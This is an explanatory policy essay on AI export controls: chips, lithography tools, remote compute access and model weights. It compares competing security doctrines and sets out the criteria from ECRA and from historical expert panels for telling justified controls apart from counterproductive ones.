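# Can Legitimate Security Controls in AI Policy Be Separated from Counterproductive Ones?

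## What are security controls in AI, and when is one counterproductive?

A security control is a restriction on who may obtain or use a technology, justified on security grounds. In artificial intelligence (AI), these controls apply to advanced chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power and AI models. Governments impose most of them by law, and AI companies impose others on their own customers.

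American controls dominate the debate, and most of them concern China. Washington began tightening its rules on advanced semiconductors in 2018, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The stated aims were to preserve the American lead in chips and computing and to keep commercial advances out of China's military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Many people who support some of these controls reject others as useless or self-defeating.

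### What can be restricted

Chipmaking equipment is furthest upstream in the supply chain. The key machines are lithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Selling one abroad means shipping a very large machine across a border, then sending spare parts and engineers for years. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) therefore call for limits on ASML's servicing of machines already in Chinese plants as well as on new sales. They identify three bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips (logic chips, memory, and the packaging that joins them) and judge logic chips the hardest to replicate. Because so few firms supply chipmaking tools, the equipment is a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain where buyers cannot easily get around a refusal to sell. But such a refusal requires several governments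 to cooperate, and Washington has had to negotiate common terms with the Netherlands and Japan.

The chips themselves are also shipped as physical goods, so a government can refuse the seller a licence and customs officers can hold the shipment. Many advanced chips are made outside the United States, so BIS also claims authority over certain foreign products that depend on American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 it extended that claim to any firm using such inputs to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Control weakens after delivery because a lawful buyer may pass the chips to a prohibited buyer or put them to a prohibited use, which is known as diversion.

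A customer can also rent chips in another country, sending data and instructions over a network and receiving results without any hardware moving. The data-centre operator can end the rental by closing the account, but for years it had no reason to under US law. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 narrows that exemption indirectly, through a licence requirement on the chips. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's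 measure of computing speed, to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. They are stored in a file that is easy to copy. A developer can guard the file by keeping it on its own servers. If it instead releases an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and neither the developer nor any government can recall the copies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) placed the weights of certain advanced unpublished models under export control. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights.

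Most users never handle a model's weights. They send queries to a provider's servers, and the provider can cut off any customer at once. This makes access to the running model the easiest layer to close in practice, but the legal basis for closing it is less clear. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates control of the weights, control of dangerous outputs and control of all access to the running model, and finds that the law fits control of the weights best. US export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw two models was the first use of export controls against access to a model.

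### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Controls usually start with a list of items, such as the Commerce Control List. According to a National Law Review guide, each item on that list has a classification number, while many everyday goods are unlisted and labelled EAR99. Listed items are not necessarily banned, and unlisted items can still be restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) names four factors that decide whether a sale needs a licence: the item's control status, the destination, the end use and the end user. BIS also publishes lists of end users that call for extra care or a licence, the best known of which is the Entity List.

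A licence requirement can range from mild to nearly absolute, depending on its review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, and of other chips scoring below 21,000 on the same performance measure, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It would take more than 570 such chips to pass the 12-million threshold for data centres. The exporter must show, among other things, that American orders will not be delayed and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers.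 An independent US laboratory must also test the product. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms apply more readily when refusal is not the default. The rule took effect on the day it was published, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual public comment period.

BIS can act even faster with an is-informed letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. The letter sets out the items or activities it covers, the review policy and how to apply. A company that ignores it faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before its first broad chip rule that October. This faster process is less even-handed, because a rival without a letter may go on selling. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed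 Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer complains that the letters treat companies unequally and cover items absent from the control list.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is known as a deemed export. US permanent residents and people with certain protected status are exempt, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not affect an AI company's ordinary customers, who never receive the weights, but would deny access to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

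A company that limits its own customers relies on a contract instead of a statute. It can ask for proof of identity, exclude a region or offer a model only to selected buyers, and it can change those terms when it likes. Customers usually risk nothing worse than a closed account. The limits apply only to that company's product, so a customer it turns away can try a competitor, whereas a published export rule binds every seller it covers.

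Export controls and access limits can overlap. An access limit restricts the use of a model or computing service that stays on the provider's machines, whoever sets the limit. In June 2026 the government used export-control law to impose one. Governments can also shape the limits that companies impose. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. The company formally imposes a limit of this kind, but the government at least partly decides who gets access.

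### Legitimate and counterproductive

"Legitimate" can refer to a control's aim, its legal authority or its expected effect. The aim is legitimate if the control addresses a real security threat and is not a bargaining chip or a punishment. The authority is legitimate if the law allows this body to impose this restriction in this way. The expected effect is legitimate if the evidence at the time gives good reason to think the control will improve security more than the alternatives would. ECRA supplies some criteria for this last judgement.

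A security control can respond to a real worry, have a legal basis and still fail. During the 1990s, American law put strong encryption in the same category as weapons and limited its sale abroad, for fear that adversaries would use it to keep their messages secret. Woodward and Rogoyski count the policy a failure because the knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. In other cases, a control's aim and legal authority are in doubt whatever its effect on security. In August 2025, BIS approved sales to China of two modified chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Whether those chips endanger anyone is a technical question, and answering it would not resolve two other problems raised by the Congressional Research Service. It reports former officials'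 unease about trading security decisions for revenue, which is an objection to the aim. It also points to a constitutional ban on export taxes and a statutory ban on licence fees, which raise doubts about the government's authority.

A control is counterproductive if it leaves the security at stake worse than the best available alternative would, including no control at all. A blanket ban that does some good can still be counterproductive if a narrower limit would have stopped the same attackers while leaving everyone else alone. A company's lost sales count only to the extent that they weaken research or industry on which security depends. Legitimacy depends partly on what officials could expect, while counterproductiveness depends on what the control does, so a control may be legitimate when adopted and turn out counterproductive three years later. Since nobody observes the alternative,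 any judgment that a control is counterproductive rests on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

### How a control defeats itself

The most familiar worry is that refusing to sell a technology gives the buyer a reason to build it. The standard precedent is satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China then developed or revived their own systems, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. Whether a control has this effect depends largely on foreign availability, the extent to which the restricted party can buy an equivalent elsewhere or make one. China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began tightening its controls, so the controls cannot have started that effort, though they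 may have sped it up.

A control can also weaken defenders. The skills that let a model break into software also let it find flaws before attackers do. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database engine early enough for it to be fixed before attackers could exploit it. A limit that keeps such tools from attackers may also keep them from the people who patch software for hospitals and power grids. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, makes this complaint about the June 2026 order. The harm depends on who loses access and whether attackers can get the same capability elsewhere.

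Allies may turn away as well. The 2025 diffusion framework gave 18 close partners preferential access and capped computing power for most other countries, including some allies, which protested. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that countries in this position may choose Chinese AI instead. Such resentment directly weakens security, because the equipment controls work only as long as the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate.

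A control can weaken the domestic industry whose lead it is meant to protect. American firms earned revenue from chip sales to China, and chip companies use part of their revenue to design their next chips. Rozenshtein warns that another control, keeping foreign staff away from model weights, would make it very hard for American developers to recruit the talent they depend on. This harm seems easier to establish than the harm from lost sales, since a firm that cannot sell in one market may find buyers in another.

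Finally, an agency can spend its effort on things that do not matter or that it cannot detect. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that transfers of algorithms, training data and models are almost always intangible, so enforcing controls on them requires specialised audits and digital forensics. Investigators assigned to these cases are unavailable to work on chip smuggling. The grey market in chips is growing faster than the apparatus meant to contain it, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

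None of these effects is enough on its own to make a control counterproductive. Almost any restriction gives its target some motive to find a substitute and costs somebody a sale. A control that hastens a rival's chip programme may still be worth having if the delay it causes in the meantime is long enough and well timed.

### Two readings of the question

Separating legitimate controls from counterproductive ones may be a question of principle, which depends on whether a consistent standard can approve some controls and reject others. An early attempt suggests that one can. Before the 2022 chip controls, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed each layer of AI technology with a single concern, the risk to security if democratic countries lost their lead in AI. It found that controls on chipmaking equipment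 would be highly effective and that controls on general-purpose AI software would be damaging. It argued that chip controls would backfire unless equipment controls came first, because the target country would otherwise invest in its own chip factories. A reader could dispute any of these judgements and still find them consistent with one another.

The question may also be about institutions. BIS, Congress, the courts and the companies have to apply any such standard to uncertain facts and partly secret evidence, under pressure from interested parties on several sides. The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that the government therefore falls back on "ad hoc legal contortions" through export controls and similar powers. Even if a standard exists, it is unclear whether an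 agency that can act overnight, by private letter, will keep to it.

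## How can one security doctrine support some limits and oppose others?

Someone who wants tighter limits on chips and looser limits on models may be applying one security doctrine to different facts. A security doctrine is a stated view of the threat and of how restriction, openness and trade each affect it. Its core premises are who threatens what, what the adversary lacks and cannot soon get elsewhere, and how much a restriction harms the country that imposes it. People reach positions on particular controls by combining these premises with facts about the item being controlled.

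Suppose an analyst fears a rival state that is short of computing power, and thinks a restriction is justified only if it prolongs the shortage. The analyst will support a limit on chips that the rival can neither make nor buy elsewhere. The same analyst will oppose a ban on foreign use of a model if the rival can download an equally good one, because the ban would drive away paying customers without depriving the rival of anything. These positions are consistent as long as the analyst considers foreign availability in both cases.

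### Deny computing power and keep the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for denying chips to China in January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers use more computing power to train them. Better methods keep reducing the cost of any given level of ability, but companies spend the savings on more capable models, so their demand for chips keeps rising. Amodei estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a time, and their lead might last because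 AI can help build better AI. Amodei did not think smuggling defeated the argument, because traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was describing AI as the likely main source of any nation's military and economic power, and therefore rejected treating it as an ordinary export. Amodei argued that democracies should share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and backed two bills then before Congress. The MATCH Act would push allies to adopt American limits on equipment, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and anything better, to China.

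In the same essay, Amodei also supports a control on models. He wants the government to be able to block a release, but only after an outside assessment, only for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and with safeguards against political favouritism. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in the race, and noted that the company also refuses service to firms majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever they operate. So holders of this doctrine ask whether a limit falls on the adversary or on a defined danger, rather than simply favouring chip controls over model controls.

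Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, gives another reason to want a lead. He told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that rules for AI are hard to write and that bad ones will slow American companies down. A country that is far ahead can therefore take its time and tolerate mistakes, he argued, while one that is level with its rival has to improvise.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, defends the causal premise in the most detail. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that computing power is China's binding constraint, and that controls can tighten it even if some chips are smuggled in. Smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, whereas training a large model takes weeks of steady work on matched hardware. FDD does not object to American companies selling AI services worldwide, because it sees the controls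 as steering the technology away from China's military without reducing sales to everyone else.

DeepSeek's success suggests that building a good model does not take so many chips, which seems to weaken this camp's case. An Asia Society essay argues that serving a model to the world is a different task, and one that takes a huge number of merely decent chips. The Chinese developer Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level when demand overwhelmed its servers. If the essay is right, selling China chips a generation old still helps it to compete. The essay also favours checks on where exported chips are, partly because Washington could then relax its licence rules for other countries.

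### Sell the American stack

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI in 2025, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thought the danger was that China and then other countries would build their AI on Huawei's chips. In his view, selling them the American "stack" (chips and the software and models that run on them) would prevent this by making them dependent on it.

The dependence argument holds that selling Nvidia chips to China makes Chinese developers reliant on American technology. A developer who buys the chips writes programs in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and trains engineers to use it. Switching supplier then means rewriting code and retraining staff. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which disputes the argument, summarizes it as the claim that this lock-in makes each further dollar of investment more likely to strengthen the American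 ecosystem. Huawei meanwhile loses sales at home. In a passage quoted by Wccftech, Sacks said that Huawei could use its Chinese market share to scale up and compete globally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China would take over if American chips were not on offer, and Sacks agreed. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share."

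Sacks nevertheless supported a limit. When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reported that he opposed selling the best and latest chips and called the H20 "deprecated". His position is consistent, but it depends on a chip being good enough to win Chinese customers from Huawei and too weak to help them catch up. The Asia Society essay implies that no such chip exists, since any chip worth buying adds to the computing power that China is short of.

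Critics also doubt that sales create dependence. Just Security considers switching away from American chips difficult but possible, noting that DeepSeek trains on them while adapting its software to run on Chinese ones. FDD adds that Beijing has made self-reliance a policy and would use any relaxation to stockpile American parts and study them. Amodei instead argued, in remarks that Analytics India Magazine reported in January 2026, that spreading American technology may make sense for network equipment or data centres, but that AI is too consequential for the same reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that Sacks himself said China had seen through the plan and preferred its own chips, and that he was unsure the approach would work.

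These points weigh most heavily against sales to China, whose government is trying to end its dependence on foreign chips and has a domestic industry to turn to. The case for selling is stronger for countries with no chipmaker of their own, because they have to depend on a foreign supplier. Sacks made this version of the argument too, warning in September 2025 that stopping American firms from selling abroad could hand the advantage to Huawei, according to Benzinga's *White House AI Czar David Sacks Warns Washington Must Let US Chipmakers* (2025).

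### Restrict military buyers, not a whole market

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants to keep advanced chips out of China's military systems and leave the rest of the market open. ITIF's May 2025 paper, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, condemns the restriction on the H20 and the diffusion framework's caps on chip sales to about 120 countries. The paper assumes that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. It also assumes that Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei, so a ban gives Chinese chipmakers the customers that American ones lose.

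ITIF nevertheless praises the joint American, Dutch and Japanese limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment. China may eventually find ways round them, but the tools are a chokepoint in the near term, and "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." ITIF admits that toolmakers will lose sales as well. It reaches different verdicts on the two kinds of controls because it judges foreign availability to be high for chips and low for lithography. Amodei and FDD also want the equipment controls, so their dispute with ITIF is narrower than its tone suggests. They disagree about how quickly China can replace American chips, and whether a seller can keep a chip sold to a civilian company out of military hands.

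### Keep models open to the world and regulate at home

Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so a country gains by spreading it widely and safely. They reject the idea that denying others access keeps the United States ahead. They add that hundreds of millions of people rely on models in commercial use, so a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026 damages trust and sends foreign users to Chinese alternatives. The day after the cut-off was ordered, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised its borderless access.

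They concede that a model with strong hacking skills could help a hostile actor if its safeguards failed, and that using export controls in response "could be justifiable". The remedy they propose is domestic regulation. They answer the usual objection, that China would overtake the United States while American companies dealt with compliance, by pointing out that China already regulates AI, and that more than 700 generative models had completed its compulsory filing by the end of 2025. They do not ask for the chip controls to be repealed, but they think the controls spurred China to build a cheaper and more independent industry.

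A regulator who holds back an unsafe model also withholds it from foreign customers, so this position holds only if those customers lose less trust when a known rule delays a product for everyone than when an order suddenly shuts them out. That seems plausible, and researchers could test it by tracking where foreign customers go after each kind of interruption.

### The AI Action Plan and the Chinese reply

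The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined parts of several doctrines. It encouraged developers to release open-weight models, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, and promoted exports of the whole American AI stack to allies and partners. PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes the plan's warning that failing to meet their demand would be "an unforced error", because they would buy from America's rivals. But the plan called for tighter enforcement against China, including features that verify a chip's location. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists broader controls on computing power and chipmaking parts, and pressure on other countries to adopt matching rules.

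The plan can support exports to allies and still deny computing power to China, because the buyers are different. Its support for open weights is harder to reconcile with that denial, because China can download the models too. The two are consistent only if China is short of chips but not of models, so that a free American model gives it little while winning users elsewhere. That premise could fail for a sufficiently dangerous model. McGuire told Schneider that if the government's reasons for the June 2026 order were sound, it could hardly permit an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The H20 decision, announced about a week before the plan, is consistent with it only if older chips do not count as the computing power the plan was meant to deny.

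Chinese officials reject the premise that their country's progress is itself a threat. In October 2026, after Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The strongest Chinese argument came a month earlier, in response to an essay by Amodei calling for slower AI development and continued chip controls. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), technology commentator Xiang Ligang said it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation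 on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power.

Amodei's position is logically consistent. He treats loss of control as a danger both countries share and military dominance as a contest between them, and a government can negotiate over one while competing in the other. Lee's practical question remains, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Beijing does not object to security controls in general. It reviews AI services before they reach its own public, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes the licensing requirement as a response to American controls. If American restrictions on civilian companies stretch national security too far, Beijing has to explain why its own licences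 for minerals used across civilian industry do not, unless it defends them as retaliation rather than on security grounds.

| Position | Controls supported | Controls opposed | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny computing power | Chips, chipmaking tools and model access for China | Blanket bans that also hit allies | China is short of computing power and cannot soon make enough |
| Sell the American stack | Newest chips to China | Older chips to China, broad limits elsewhere | Customers who build on American chips find it hard to leave |
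| Restrict military buyers | Military sales, advanced chipmaking tools | Chip bans on a whole market | China can replace chips sooner than lithography tools |
| Keep models open | Safety rules at home | Bans on foreign use of models | Denial sends users to close substitutes |
| AI Action Plan | Chips and chipmaking tools to adversaries | Limits on open weights and on sales to allies | China lacks chips, and allies will buy Chinese AI if they cannot buy American |
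| Chinese government | Review of AI services at home, rare earth licences | Limits aimed at Chinese companies | The dangers of AI are shared, whoever builds it |

### A consistency test

A reader can check whether a speaker is applying a doctrine or just defending a preference by identifying the speaker's premise, applying it to one control the speaker likes and one the speaker dislikes, and asking what finding would reverse each verdict. McGuire is a useful test case because he supports strict chip controls but criticised the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. His premise is roughly that a control is worth having if it slows China more than it slows the United States and its allies.

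The order does badly by that standard. It barred every foreigner, and because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the models from Americans too. McGuire complained to Schneider that Canadians lost access while loopholes still let chips reach China. But if the flaw in the models' safeguards was so dangerous that it needed closing within hours, a total shutdown might have been right regardless of its effect on the American lead. McGuire accepts this and says he does not know how serious the flaw was. His full doctrine therefore includes a second threat, misuse of a powerful model by anyone, which the premise about China does not cover.

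McGuire thinks chip controls pass the test because China cannot make enough advanced chips and American companies can sell theirs elsewhere. He would have to change his mind if Chinese developers kept pace using the chips they can make or rent, or if lost sales held back American chip design more than the chip shortage held back China.

It also helps to test the doctrine on a case the speaker did not choose as an example. Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research, so McGuire's premise implies restricting their access to those models. He does favour restricting it, provided the limit is targeted. He would have failed the test if he had exempted models simply because they are models.

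The test also exposes arguments that are applied to one control but not another. FDD maintains that leaks do not discredit chip controls. Anyone who agrees cannot dismiss a control on model weights merely because weights leak. The doctrine may still have a good factual reason to treat the two differently, because a smuggled chip adds one chip to China's supply, whereas one leaked copy of the weights can be duplicated without limit.

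A doctrine can pass the test and still be false. Anthropic and Nvidia both have commercial interests at stake, but that doesn't make either company's doctrine false.

### Can a flexible doctrine justify anything?

An obvious objection is that a clever advocate can always find a factual difference between the limits they support and the ones they oppose. The Biden administration's doctrine was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Triolo argues that the yard kept growing because officials never clearly defined "advanced". In October 2022 they set the threshold for logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation, when leading manufacturers were already producing 7- and 5-nanometre chips. They tightened the chip rules in 2023 after Nvidia redesigned its products to comply, and in 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, another chip designed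 to comply.

Advocates of export controls have also treated apparent evidence against them as support. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important", while ITIF cited the same success as a sign that they were failing. FDD takes the black market in chips as proof that the controls are working. If both smuggling and its absence count as evidence that a control works, neither can be used to test whether it does.

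Officials who move a threshold because a manufacturer designed a chip to fall just under it are still pursuing the same purpose, which answers part of this objection. The H20 was a harder case because the 2022 rule was aimed at chips for training the most advanced models, and the H20's strength was in running models already trained. Restricting it required a new premise, that China's capacity to run models matters as well. That premise may be correct, but its supporters should state it openly and apply it to other controls, such as those on rented computing power.

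Supporters of the doctrine can answer the rest of the objection only by saying in advance what would count as failure. Amodei's 2025 argument does this fairly well because it gives a quantity (millions of chips) and a date (2026 or 2027) that later events can contradict. His appeals to an American "lead" are less specific. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead covers, how large it must be and how long it must last. Without answers, supporters can cite a shrinking lead as a reason to tighten controls or a growing lead as proof that they work.

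Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended H200 chip sales to China on the ground that AI progress had levelled off, but accepted that a strict blockade might make sense if AI far beyond human ability were close. Progress then sped up sharply from about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By Brookings' own reasoning, the case for selling the chips is now weaker. However, Brookings also argued that Chinese companies were building capable models on their own chips, and faster progress does not refute that.

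## What criteria have lawmakers and expert panels set for a justified control?

Congress and several expert panels have tried to define in advance what makes a security control justified. The legal tests are in ECRA, the 2018 export control statute. The panels, which reported between 1976 and 1991, were concerned mainly with the Soviet Union, but they too had to decide which parts of a fast-moving civilian technology were worth protecting.

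### What ECRA asks of a control

Section 4811 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title states Congress's general policy that the government should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for one of two purposes. The first is to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US national security. The second is to further US foreign policy significantly or to meet international obligations. The necessity requirement excludes a control that achieves nothing and, on a natural reading, one that goes further than its purpose requires.

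The other principles in section 4811 serve competing aims. Controls should help preserve American military superiority, but officials must keep checking whether they weaken American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. Congress treated that leadership as a matter of national security that depends on competing in global markets. It considered controls most effective when several countries apply them, and unilateral controls generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item from foreign sources. It wanted the government to use unilateral controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. The system must be transparent, predictable and timely, yet flexible enough to meet new threats.

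Section 4817 of the U.S. Code covers a narrower matter, the "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but fall outside the existing categories of critical technology. Several agencies must work together to identify them, using both public and classified information. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how effectively controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must include a public notice and comment period.

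The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the technologies the agencies have identified, considering the destination, end use and end user. At a minimum, exports to countries under a US arms embargo normally need a licence. The State Department must also ask the relevant international export control group to add the technology to its list. If the group has not done so after three years, the law does not end the US control, but the agency in charge may decide whether national security still warrants a unilateral one.

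### Which of these rules bind officials

The firmest duties are in section 4817, where the process "shall" take the three considerations into account and "shall" include a comment period. These duties apply only when the government identifies emerging and foundational technologies. It can impose other controls under its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813. Even where the duties apply, officials can find that all three considerations count against a control and still impose it. Section 4817(b) also allows interim controls such as is-informed letters, and officials relied on that subsection against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

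Section 4811 is a statement of policy. The government "should" limit unilateral controls, but it "must" evaluate the effect of controls on American leadership. Congress didn't define how much harm is acceptable, so a critic would struggle to prove a breach of the second duty. The closing paragraph seems stricter, because it lets officials use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed before it. Read literally, this might forbid any control that protected military superiority but reduced American competitiveness. A more workable reading is that officials must consider all the objectives and may not pursue unrelated ones.

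This freedom is much older than ECRA. According to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, it began as an emergency power in 1940 and became part of the peacetime system in 1949. The 1949 law let the executive branch choose what to control, exempted its rules from the usual public participation and made court review less likely. Those features survived three major revisions, but in 1969 Congress began requiring an explicit justification for continuing to control items that potential enemies could get from suppliers outside the United States.

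### The Bucy report: know-how before products

In 1976 a Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon on technology exports to Communist countries. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices all concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products. A country that learns to make a product, rather than just buying it to use, can go on to improve it, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

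The subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Factories handed over ready to run came top, with licences that included extensive teaching close behind, and trade exhibits came bottom. They found that engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. Officials were receiving more than 200 licence requests a day and, in the task force's view, spending too much time on ordinary sales. It wanted them to approve most of these quickly and concentrate on cases that stood out on five questions:

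- Does the product have significant military utility in itself, judging by its performance?
- Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability that supports strategic products or technologies?
- Does the transaction involve active steps to transfer technology?
- Does it convey technology in a form that helps with design or manufacturing?
- Is the technology changing quickly?

The task force also said the United States should refuse to export a technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer. If the buyer was instead on the same path as the United States but some way behind, the gap would narrow anyway, so officials could approve the export once it no longer gave the buyer much of a gain.

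The task force gave little weight to promises about end use. A buyer who promises to use a machine for civilian work can still make military goods with it, and a seller has little reason to report its own customer. The task force preferred to judge a product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what it enables any user to do.

ASML's lithography machines closely fit the report's category of "keystone" equipment, which completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose machines. AI chips are harder to place. A buyer learns little about making chips from having one, which counts in favour of the sale. But the buyer can use the chip to produce AI models without that knowledge, so the chip's intrinsic utility could count against the sale. The rule of putting know-how before products therefore gives less guidance on AI chips than it first appears to.

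The task force and its subcommittees included executives from Intel, Boeing and General Electric, whose companies would benefit if products were easier to sell. But the task force also asked for tighter limits on know-how, which some American companies were selling to raise cash.

### The Corson report: when to leave research alone

By 1982 some officials wanted to restrict what American universities shared with foreign scientists. A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the idea in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It recommended no restrictions of any kind on university research unless the work involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

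- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

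A field that failed even one criterion was left open. Research on monoclonal antibodies, a type of laboratory-made protein, was moving fast, for example, but offered no significant military advantage. Aerodynamic design had obvious military uses, but it was mature and changed slowly.

The panel thought officials should consider classifying government-funded work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It also saw a few "gray areas" that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. In these areas, a written agreement could bar citizens of designated countries from participating directly in a project and give the funding agency 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript. The agreement could impose no other restrictions, and the university kept the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to count such restrictions regularly so that officials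 could judge their long-term effects.

The evidence behind these limits was mixed. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a damaging scale. But it found no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused any of the serious losses it examined. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trading had done more harm.

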